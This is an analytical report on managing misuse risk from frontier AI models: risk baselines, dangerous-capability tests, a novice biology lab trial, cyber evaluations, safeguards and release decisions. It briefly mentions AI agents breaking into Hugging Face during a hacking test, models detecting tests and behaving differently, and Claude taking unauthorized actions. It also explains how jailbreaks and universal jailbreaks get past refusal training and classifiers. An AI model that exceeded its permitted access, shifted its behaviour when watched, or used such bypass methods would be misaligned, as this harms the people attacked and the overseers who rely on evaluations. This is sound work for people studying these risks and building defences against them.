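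Requiring proof that a model adds risk is a problem when few people are gathering evidence. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and other models, so a lack of evidence of added risk may just mean that nobody has checked.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

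### The moving baseline

The main objection to using marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the risk starts at 100 and each of five releases raises it by 20%. Each developer could truthfully report an increase of only 20%, but the risk would reach 249, about two and a half times its original level.

A developer can also make the increase look smaller by splitting it across releases. If the limit were 10% per release, a company could still reach a 20% increase by releasing an intermediate model first. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes this point and adds that the number of companies matters. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, though no single company's contribution looks alarming.

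Some companies use a moving baseline in their own rules. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six developers' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. For example, OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor.

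This makes some sense, because strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. But the company has to know how capable the other model is and how well its safeguards work, which competitors often keep secret. Developers can struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Williams and colleagues also point out that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone, and that one careless developer could prompt several others to relax their safeguards at once. They doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

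### Fixed dates and other replies

The simplest remedy is to fix the date of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline that includes only the technology of a given year, such as 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. The five releases above would show risk increases of 20%, 44%, 73%, 107% and 149% against a fixed baseline, so a limit of 50% would have stopped the third.

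The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed date could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards. A fixed date also gets harder to apply over time, because defences change and researchers will struggle to find people for a comparison group who have never learned anything from a chatbot.

European transport regulators use a moving baseline without this problem. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art, so the standard can get stricter but not looser. This rule would be difficult to copy for AI because earlier open-weight models remain available when a new one is released, whereas a new train usually replaces an old one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for this reason that developers should not justify an open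 release by comparing it with their previous one. If a company withdraws a closed model, the risk may fall again.

A company deciding whether to release a model should compare it with what is already available, because it needs to know what the release would change. Anyone assessing whether AI has made the world more dangerous needs a baseline set at a fixed date. Developers could report both comparisons, and they should at least say which baseline they used, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends. Limiting the total added risk would require a regulator or another body that can see how much all the companies are adding.

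In NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to account for tools "already available to threat actors, such as existing models". The baseline for measuring added risk therefore changes as new models become available, and the guidance sets no limit on how much it can change.

### Putting numbers on the risk

When there are no past cases to count, researchers who want numerical risk estimates have to ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that US nuclear regulators do the same for the risks of power plants. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure in which experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them.

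*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable attackers. It estimates the four terms in the formula above, first for attackers with no useful AI and then for attackers with unrestricted access to it. It divides each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. For each step, it estimates the probability of success given that the previous step succeeded, which avoids assuming that the steps are independent.

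To link the estimates to AI, the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of hacking tasks for models. Experts read each task and estimated how much attackers would gain from a model able to solve it. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each made up to 50 estimates per round for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts.

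The 2025 models increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The phishing result is weakly supported, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The decrease was partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average.

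Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario involving smaller companies. They largely agreed on how likely each step was to succeed, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies the terms, these differences compounded, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. One human expert appears to have ignored the baseline, giving a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it.

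Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions because they did not model how defenders would respond, and because data on attacks is incomplete, as hackers rarely publicise their failures. They published the figures so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is hard when one expert rates a risk "high" and another rates it "moderate".

More experts would help, but few people know enough about both AI and the relevant kind of attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop where participants worried that nobody had properly validated estimates from language models. They still wanted to test the approach because human experts are scarce and expensive.

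Forecasts of biological risk vary even more widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. Counting only 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the expected toll would rise from 300 to 1,500 deaths a year, a marginal risk of 1,200. The experts thought precautions could prevent most of such an increase. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

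*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 forecasters and experts. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although it should have been close to 1.5% because o3 had already matched the virologists. The question was slightly broader, as it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the figure should if anything have been higher. The groups were different, but people also probably found the virology test less alarming once a model had passed it.

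The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of those in the later survey were at or below 0.005%, and a quarter were at or above 1%, 200 times as high. Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again after learning that AI had given novices no significant help in a laboratory trial. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues found that the range was much narrower after participants had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

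## Measuring dangerous capabilities

A single laboratory trial lowered many of those forecasts. Most tests of dangerous abilities resemble a real attack much less than that trial did, so their results are harder to interpret. Measuring these abilities is the first half of Objective 4 in NIST AI 800-1, and the results largely determine how strong a model's safeguards need to be.

### From question sets to trials with people

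Appendix C of the guidance describes the main kinds of test. They range roughly from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic, though the U.S. AI Safety Institute did not rank them.

| Test | What happens | What success can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model answers fixed questions, for example on virology | The model has relevant knowledge | Whether anyone could use that knowledge in practice |
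| Questions with tools | The model can also run code or specialist software | It can solve well-defined technical problems | Whether it could find and define the problems itself |
| Computer task | The model works on a computer, for example to break into a practice server | It can carry out a chain of actions without help | Whether it could cope with larger, defended targets |
| Expert review | A specialist questions the model as an attacker might and grades its answers | The advice is accurate and detailed enough to be useful | Whether a novice would ask the right questions or could follow the answers |
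| Uplift study | People attempt a task with or without the model's help | How much the model changes what people achieve | Effects too small to detect with that number of people, and effects on other kinds of people |

Grading is easiest when there is a clear right answer. A computer can mark multiple-choice questions and check whether a model has broken into a practice server. Judging whether a page of laboratory advice would help a terrorist is harder, so an expert usually compares the advice with a rubric, a list of what a useful answer must contain. Developers can have another model apply the rubric more cheaply, but the institute warned that this can introduce further error.

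Evaluators also have to decide how closely the task should resemble real misuse. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, but they can ask them to grow a harmless virus using similar methods, or test the model on one difficult step of the process. With software, the test can sometimes be almost identical to a real attack, as when a company authorises an attempt to break into its own systems.

### Why failing a cheap test is more informative than passing it

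The institute suggested starting with inexpensive tests that could show a model lacks dangerous abilities, and running more precise, expensive ones only if the first results are unclear or worrying. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one. If it answers them all, more precise tests are needed because it might still be of little use in a laboratory.

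Suppose 10 out of 100 models could help someone carry out an attack. All 10 pass an easy test, but so do 36 of the 90 harmless models. None of the 54 models that fail is dangerous, so their developers can stop testing. Only 10 of the 46 that pass, or about 22%, are dangerous. These numbers are invented, but any test that is much easier than the attack will give the same kind of result.

This works only if the test is easier than the attack for models as well as for people. Models' abilities are uneven, and one that can solve a hard mathematical problem may misread a simple diagram. An attacker may also be able to do the part that the model can't. Someone with a biology degree might need help with just one step, so a model with a poor overall score could still be useful to them.

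Question sets are the cheapest tests to run, and the government is still producing new ones. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the AI company Scale published a question set called DualChem in October 2026 to help agencies judge the risk models pose in chemistry. CAISSI has also drafted NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated tests of this kind. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the draft until March 2026, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

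Even a simple percentage needs care. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, or 80%. If evaluators care only about those 200 questions, the main uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again, and they can reduce it by repeating the test. If they want to know how the model would do on similar questions, they also have to allow for luck in which questions the test contained. The usual formula gives:

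1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

The model's accuracy on similar questions would therefore probably be within about 5.5 percentage points of 80%. AI 800-3, a NIST publication on the statistics of evaluations, distinguishes accuracy on the test's own questions from accuracy on similar questions and compares ways of estimating each. Simple averaging gave wider ranges than necessary for both, and a statistical model gave the narrowest range for accuracy on similar questions. Accuracy on similar questions is usually what matters for misuse, because an attacker won't be asking the questions in the test.

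### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates. About half studied biological subjects, a third studied other sciences and technical subjects, and the rest studied the humanities or other subjects.

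Everyone had safety training and four hours of training in using language models. The team randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only, with AI tools blocked. The companies' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without that safeguard.

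Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had goals but no instructions. They had to work out which materials to order from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could retry a task as often as they liked. The five tasks together resembled reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence:

1. Measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette.
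2. Keep human cells alive and growing.
3. Assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning).
4. Produce a virus. The team used adeno-associated virus, which is common in gene therapy and isn't known to cause disease.
5. Measure the amount of RNA in a sample.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the second, third and fourth tasks, the core of the process. The team chose this outcome before the trial began, and the people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not having finished.

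| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, all participants | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

Almost nobody in either group completed the core tasks, and the groups' totals differed by one person. The P value for the main outcome was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three quarters of the time.

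The results for growing cells were more favourable to the group with models, which also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. This is weaker evidence because the people who stay in a trial may differ between the groups. The team also compared several other tasks, which makes it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by chance.

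### What the trial could not rule out

The published interval for the core tasks is a ratio. The marginal risk formula in the previous section uses a difference, which can be calculated from the same counts:

difference = 4/77 − 5/76 ≈ 0.052 − 0.066 = −0.014

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

95% interval = −0.014 ± 1.96 × 0.038

This range runs from −8.8 percentage points (favouring the internet group) to +6.1 points (favouring the group with models). The formula is unreliable when so few people succeed. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable with small counts, gives a slightly wider range, from −9.9 to +6.9 points.

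At the upper end, access to a model would roughly double the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13.5%, or 69 more successes per thousand people attempting the same work. The published interval for the ratio includes even larger relative effects, up to 2.62 times. The trial's results are also consistent with the models making people considerably less likely to finish.

The trial was too small to be conclusive. With the usual two-sided test, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. But a fourfold increase, like the one in the previous section's invented example, looks unlikely because it is well outside the interval.

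Hong and colleagues then looked for weaker effects by combining the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success 1.32 times as likely on the core tasks (95% range 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 times as likely on a "typical" task of this sort, including ones not in the trial (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

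The results on partial progress suggest the same conclusion. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without on 21 of them. Partial progress matters because the trial ended after eight weeks, while an attacker could keep going. However, the participants had a stocked laboratory, which many attackers would struggle to obtain.

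The chat records help explain why the models didn't do more. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for molecular cloning they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner but were about as likely as those without to order the right items. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

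### Stronger models and other uplift studies

The trial tested models from 2025, and its upper limits shouldn't be used for current ones. In mid-2025, the best models could complete software tasks that took a skilled person an hour or two, and by late 2026 they often finished tasks that would take a day or more. This progress doesn't show that newer models would be better at teaching someone to handle cells. But choosing DNA sequences and materials is largely desk work, and a model that can run biological software and check its own answers may make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

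Studies of written or computer-based work have found much larger effects. In a trial Anthropic ran for the May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% on the grading rubric, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times as high. In February 2026, researchers at Scale and other organisations reported that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without on a range of computer-based biology tasks (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9).

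These studies used different people, models and tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, it makes sense that models help more when the result is a piece of text, because a model can write most of a plan itself but can't physically do lab work.

Hong and colleagues found few other laboratory studies, all of them small or short, with ten participants or fewer in the pilots. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons and research centre, in which staff with no experience of biological laboratory work used either an AI model or the internet alone. After trying the procedure on volunteers, the researchers concluded that uplift studies should not aim for statistical tests. They preferred detailed accounts of how people used the model, which might reveal, for example,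 that having the model refuse to give instructions for a particular machine would be a useful safeguard.

The Los Alamos researchers are right that a detailed account can help identify a remedy, and the chat records from the larger trial are a good example. But developers need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies when they decide whether a model requires stronger protection before release, even if, as the researchers argued, regulators and designers don't currently need one. Developers can't determine how large the effect is from a description of a few volunteers.

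People's impressions of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for measurement. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In the laboratory trial, the group with models became less convinced over time that the models had helped, while the group without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

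### Guidance on running uplift studies

The US government is now writing guidance specifically on these studies, which NIST AI 800-1 covered in only a few table entries. CAISSI published a draft, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" here means AI.)

Researchers don't agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers use the word for an increase in ability that may create risk, while others use it for any measurable improvement in people's work. It also objects that the word assumes improvement, which can bias how researchers design and report a study. The laboratory trial, for instance, used a one-sided test for its main outcome, which can only show that the models helped.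 That is defensible in a study of danger, but the test would not detect whether the models made people perform worse.

The paper recommends replacing "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison. The laboratory trial would then be described as a randomised trial of whether mid-2025 models without safety classifiers, compared with internet access alone, helped people with little laboratory experience complete three tasks. This description is clumsy, but it would stop people citing the trial as evidence about experts or 2026 models.

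A harder problem is that companies can release new models before a trial's results are published. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results came out the following February, the companies had released newer models. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions from interviews with 16 people who work on such trials. One is a shared library of standard tasks, so that each team doesn't have to design and test its own. Another is evaluation infrastructure with recorded versions, so that researchers can establish exactly what participants used. Companies often update a chatbot without changing its name, so researchers might otherwise not know that participants in the last week of a long trial used a different model from those in the first.

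These measures would make a trial easier to repeat, but they wouldn't shorten the time cells take to grow. Developers could reduce the delay by preparing the trial before a model is finished and testing only the steps at which earlier models failed. If novices still couldn't choose the right materials with a new model's help, there would be little reason to spend another eight weeks on the full sequence.

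### Cyber tests on puzzles and on networks

Evaluators can test hacking ability faster because the model does the work itself on a computer and the result is usually clear. Many tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a deliberate flaw to find a hidden piece of text. In December 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes published the results of joint tests of OpenAI's o1 model. In the US tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public puzzles, while the best earlier model solved 35%.

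That is a difference of four puzzles, which is weak evidence that o1 was better at hacking. It is also unclear what a puzzle score means outside the test. Every puzzle has a solution by design, and the model starts with the information that there is a flaw to find. In a real network, most of what an attacker looks at is useless, and getting into one machine is often only the first step.

The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has built more realistic tests. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial exploration to full control, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level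 puzzles.

The puzzle score shows that the model was better than earlier ones, none of which had solved any expert-level puzzle before April 2025. The simulation shows that it could sometimes carry out a long attack from beginning to end without help, which is much closer to what a criminal wants. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate is wide, from about 11% to 60%. But even 11% would be worrying, because attackers can choose many targets.

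The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test therefore supported a conclusion about small, poorly defended networks but did not show whether the model could get into a well-defended bank. The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed searching for flaws in real software and authorised attacks on real systems as tests that match real attacks even more closely. It thought these tests may show directly how useful a model would be to an attacker, whereas puzzles mainly help compare models.

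Realistic tests are also more dangerous to run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while taking a test of hacking ability. Their attack was stronger evidence of what they could do than any score, but it was the kind of harm the tests are meant to help prevent. Evaluators should therefore put much more work into isolating a model as its tests become more realistic.

The American government has continued testing models under the centre's newer names. NIST lists 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all open-weight Chinese models.

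### Drawing out a model's best performance

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers didn't try hard enough to find it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to get the best performance they can from the model by rewording requests, giving it suitable software and fine-tuning it for the task. If a determined attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the result.

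The number of attempts can matter as much as skill. A model that completes a simulated attack 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

An attacker can benefit from repeated attempts when failure has few consequences and success is obvious, as is often the case in hacking. However, real attempts are not fully independent, and a failed one may alert the victim. In a laboratory, each attempt may take weeks, so the average success rate per attempt is a better guide there. Evaluators should report both this rate and the success rate over as many attempts as the attacker in the threat profile could make.

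The number of agents in a test also affects its results. Hundreds of agents coordinated in the Hugging Face break-in, and a test of one agent alone for an hour would probably have given a much lower estimate of what the models could do.

How much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's capabilities depends on the threat profile. If the profile describes a novice, a trial in which novices use the model badly is realistic. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), but the interval is too wide to show that heavier use doesn't help. If the profile describes a state with its own AI specialists, testers need to try everything those specialists would, including fine-tuning. A developer can also run both kinds of test, since the gap between the results shows how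 much more dangerous the model might become as people learn to use it.

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators have reason to think the model performed as well as it could.

### Leaked questions and tests that every model passes

Test questions can get into a model's training data, because developers collect much of that data from the internet, where people publish and discuss the questions. The model may then reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out. A leaked test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the test can't be used to show that a model is harmless, which is the main use of a cheap test.

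The institute recommended avoiding overlap between training data and test questions, and measuring any that remains. Developers can search the training data for long runs of words from the test, but this will miss translations and paraphrases. They can also write new questions after training ends and see whether the model does worse on them than on the old ones.

Evaluators can avoid most leaks by keeping the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that grades models in selected areas on data available only on that platform (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But outside researchers then can't check for wrong answers or badly worded questions. A sensible compromise is to publish a small sample and let a few independent experts inspect the rest.

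Even a secret test stops being useful once every model does well on it. If all the leading models score about 95%, the test can't show which is most capable or that any of them is safe. Models have already matched experts on some of the tests developers relied on most, including the virology test in the previous section.

Developers can respond by writing harder questions, but these don't necessarily bring a test closer to real misuse. A model might fail a question that most professors can't answer and still teach a student everything needed for a simpler attack. Beyond a certain point, a developer has to use more realistic tests or assume that the model is dangerous and protect it accordingly. Anthropic took the second approach with Claude Opus 4.

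### Too few specialists

Writing good test questions requires subject experts, and so does any test more involved than a question set. Experts on biological and chemical weapons are rare, and some of what they know is secret. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that developers may not have access to the right experts. A small company might have nobody who could tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus was useful or just sounded convincing.

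The shortage of specialists affects results as well as costs. If one specialist writes the rubric and grades all the answers, their mistaken belief about which step is hardest could distort the whole evaluation. A second specialist grading a sample independently would reveal some of these problems. Using a model to grade answers frees specialists for other work, but a developer still needs them to check a sample of the model's grades, especially for answers that are fluent but wrong.

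Government laboratories employ many of the people with the relevant knowledge and can do classified work, so they could supply test questions or run the most sensitive tests themselves. Developers would then see a score without the details, and would have to trust that the test measured the right thing. They would need some reason to trust it, since NIST itself says that many evaluations of AI systems "do not precisely articulate what has been measured".

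## Safeguards and the decision to deploy

If tests suggest that a model could help an attacker, its developer has to choose safeguards, test how well they work and decide who should get the model. NIST AI 800-1 covers safeguard testing in the second half of Objective 4 and the other two steps in Objective 5.

### What each safeguard achieves

The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed safeguards in Appendix B for every stage from training to everyday use. It warned that some work much better than others and that developers should rely on a safeguard only if they have evidence that it works. Some safeguards also have drawbacks, such as less privacy for users.

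The earliest measure is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. With the protein models described in the second section, anyone with the missing data could undo this for less than $80. Results for language models are more encouraging. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models stayed poor at the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and the filtering had little effect on their performance in other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information in the user's request, so filtering does less to limit an agent that can search the web. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones.

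Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by rewarding it for doing so. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but the knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights. The institute noted that such models often comply if someone rewords a request or adds text to it, a technique known as a jailbreak. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that refusal training alone stopped only 14% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts in a test of one of its models.

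Many developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. In 2024, Anthropic described plans for a fast classifier that would score each answer as the main model writes it and could cut it off. In slower checks afterwards, a model that needs little compute would scan the text and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. When staff learned of a new jailbreak, they would retrain the classifiers to recognise it.

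In the January 2025 test, adding classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also blocked about 0.4% more of ordinary traffic and increased the computing needed by about 24%. Anthropic later reduced the extra computing to about 1%, so it is no longer a strong reason to omit the classifiers.

Developers of closed models can also limit what each account can do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested reserving the riskiest features for users who are unlikely to misuse them, and restricting people who try to get around safeguards. It also advised caution about letting customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, because they could weaken its refusals. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, and its 2024 plan was to vet them for trustworthiness and the value of their work.

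The public evidence is weakest for account limits. A suspended user can open a new account or borrow someone else's, and companies publish little about how often this happens. The limits probably still make jailbreaks harder to develop, since an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may lose the account first.

Combined safeguards work best if they fail for different reasons. If refusal training lets through 20% of attempts and a classifier lets through 5% of those, only 1% of attempts succeed. But an attacker can search for a wording that gets past both.

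### Testing safeguards as an attacker would

A red team's failure to get past the safeguards is reassuring only if the team has as much skill, time and access as a real attacker would. If the team has less of any of these, the developer should make its work easier, for example by explaining how the classifiers work or dividing a long task into parts.

The team also needs a goal that it can clearly reach or miss, such as getting complete and correct answers to ten set questions within two weeks. "Try to break the model" is a poor goal because almost any odd answer could count as success. The institute advised that any task used as a substitute for real misuse should be at least as easy as the real task.

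The guidance also recommends that testers be independent of the developer and have a reason to succeed, such as a reward. The developer should consider waiving its terms of service and any legal claims against testers, since a criminal would ignore both. Repeating the tests on the model without its safeguards shows how much protection they add.

Time makes a large difference. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past a demonstration version of its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, and one did so with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any request in a subject. If such a discovery takes 3,700 hours on average, a red team working for 200 hours would have only about a 5% chance of making one:

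1 − e^(−200/3,700) ≈ 0.05

This estimate is rough because it depends on a single discovery. Still, a small team could easily miss a weakness that thousands of users would find within days of release.

Developers can make up some of the difference with automation. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated red-teaming system to find jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers, and compared the results with the jailbreaks it paid outsiders for between April and September 2026. In October it announced that it had met its goal of finding at least as much with its own methods as all the bounty hunters combined. A developer can also repeat automated tests whenever it changes a classifier. However, Anthropic judged the comparison itself, and well-funded attackers could build similar systems.

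Outside testers have also found that safeguards are improving, but they have not found one that stops every attacker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts took about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. The later model's safeguards are a real obstacle to a novice, but a patient expert can still get past them.

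### The rule for releasing a model

A developer can decide on a release by taking its estimate of the residual risk (what remains with the safeguards working), adding a margin of safety and comparing the total with its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept:

estimated residual risk + margin of safety ≤ risk tolerance

If the total is higher, the developer should restrict the release, delay it or stop. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice amounts to much the same rule, though it isn't written as a formula. The institute recommended a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, and said the margin should also allow for what attackers will learn after the release.

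The invented example from the fifth section shows how the rule works. Ten unskilled attackers each try once a year. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.06 without the model and 0.24 with its full help, so an unprotected model adds 0.18. Suppose the company will tolerate 0.02 added attacks a year, or one every 50 years. Suppose also that 2 of 20 testers, with the skills and time of such attackers, get the model's full help despite the safeguards:

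residual risk = 0.18 × 2/20 = 0.018

This is just within the tolerance. But with only 20 testers, the true share of attackers who would get through could plausibly be as high as 30%, the upper end of the 95% interval. At 30%, the residual risk would be 0.054, so the company needs a margin of 0.036:

0.018 + 0.036 = 0.054

The total is well above 0.02, so the company should not release the model to everyone in this form. It could instead restrict access to verified institutions. If only one in ten of the attackers could then get access, the total would fall to about 0.005.

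The company could also delay the release and improve its classifiers. If none of 60 new testers then got through, the best estimate of the success rate would be zero, but the upper end of the confidence interval would still be about 6%, so the company should count the risk as 0.011.

It also has to allow for jailbreaks that people discover later. Suppose someone publishes one each year, and all ten attackers can use it until the company fixes the problem. If the repair takes a week, this adds:

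0.18 × 7/365 ≈ 0.0035

The total is about 0.014, which is acceptable. If the repair takes four weeks, the total rises to about 0.025 and the company should not go ahead. The speed of a developer's response can therefore determine whether a release is justified. If the company could neither restrict access nor improve its safeguards enough, it would have to stop.

Real developers have hardly any of these numbers. Even the experts' forecasts in the fifth section differed by a factor of 200. In comments on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued that risk estimates are too unreliable to base a release decision on. They said developers should use a risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability that require particular protections. Testers can measure an ability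 more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an attack.

Safety margins are also hard to quantify. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, aimed for tests that would give warning while a model was still a factor of six below a dangerous level in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

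### Releasing Mythos to a few users first

Staged release is the most cautious way to put a closed model into use. The developer first gives access to a small group, then widens access if nothing goes wrong or withdraws the model if something does.

According to Gizmodo, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would not release its Mythos models to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had suggested the same approach, working with security professionals to fix bugs before a wider release.

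Two months later, Anthropic tried to make the model's abilities available while preventing their misuse. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that the company considered Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for public release, and that Fable is the same model with safeguards. In terms of the rule above, Anthropic judged that the safeguards made the residual risk of a public release acceptable. The Center pointed out that if people could easily jailbreak Fable, it might pose its own national security risks.

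A restricted release helps defenders most if they can fix the problem during their head start. Software companies can repair a flaw in days or weeks, though many of their customers take longer to install the repair. Defenders have no comparably quick remedy for a new biological virus (see the second section). The head start also ends when another company releases a similar model. The developer chooses who gets protection first, so a large bank may repair its systems months before a small hospital hears of the flaw.

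OpenAI has also released some models to selected partners first, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). In November 2026, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

### Capability thresholds at three companies

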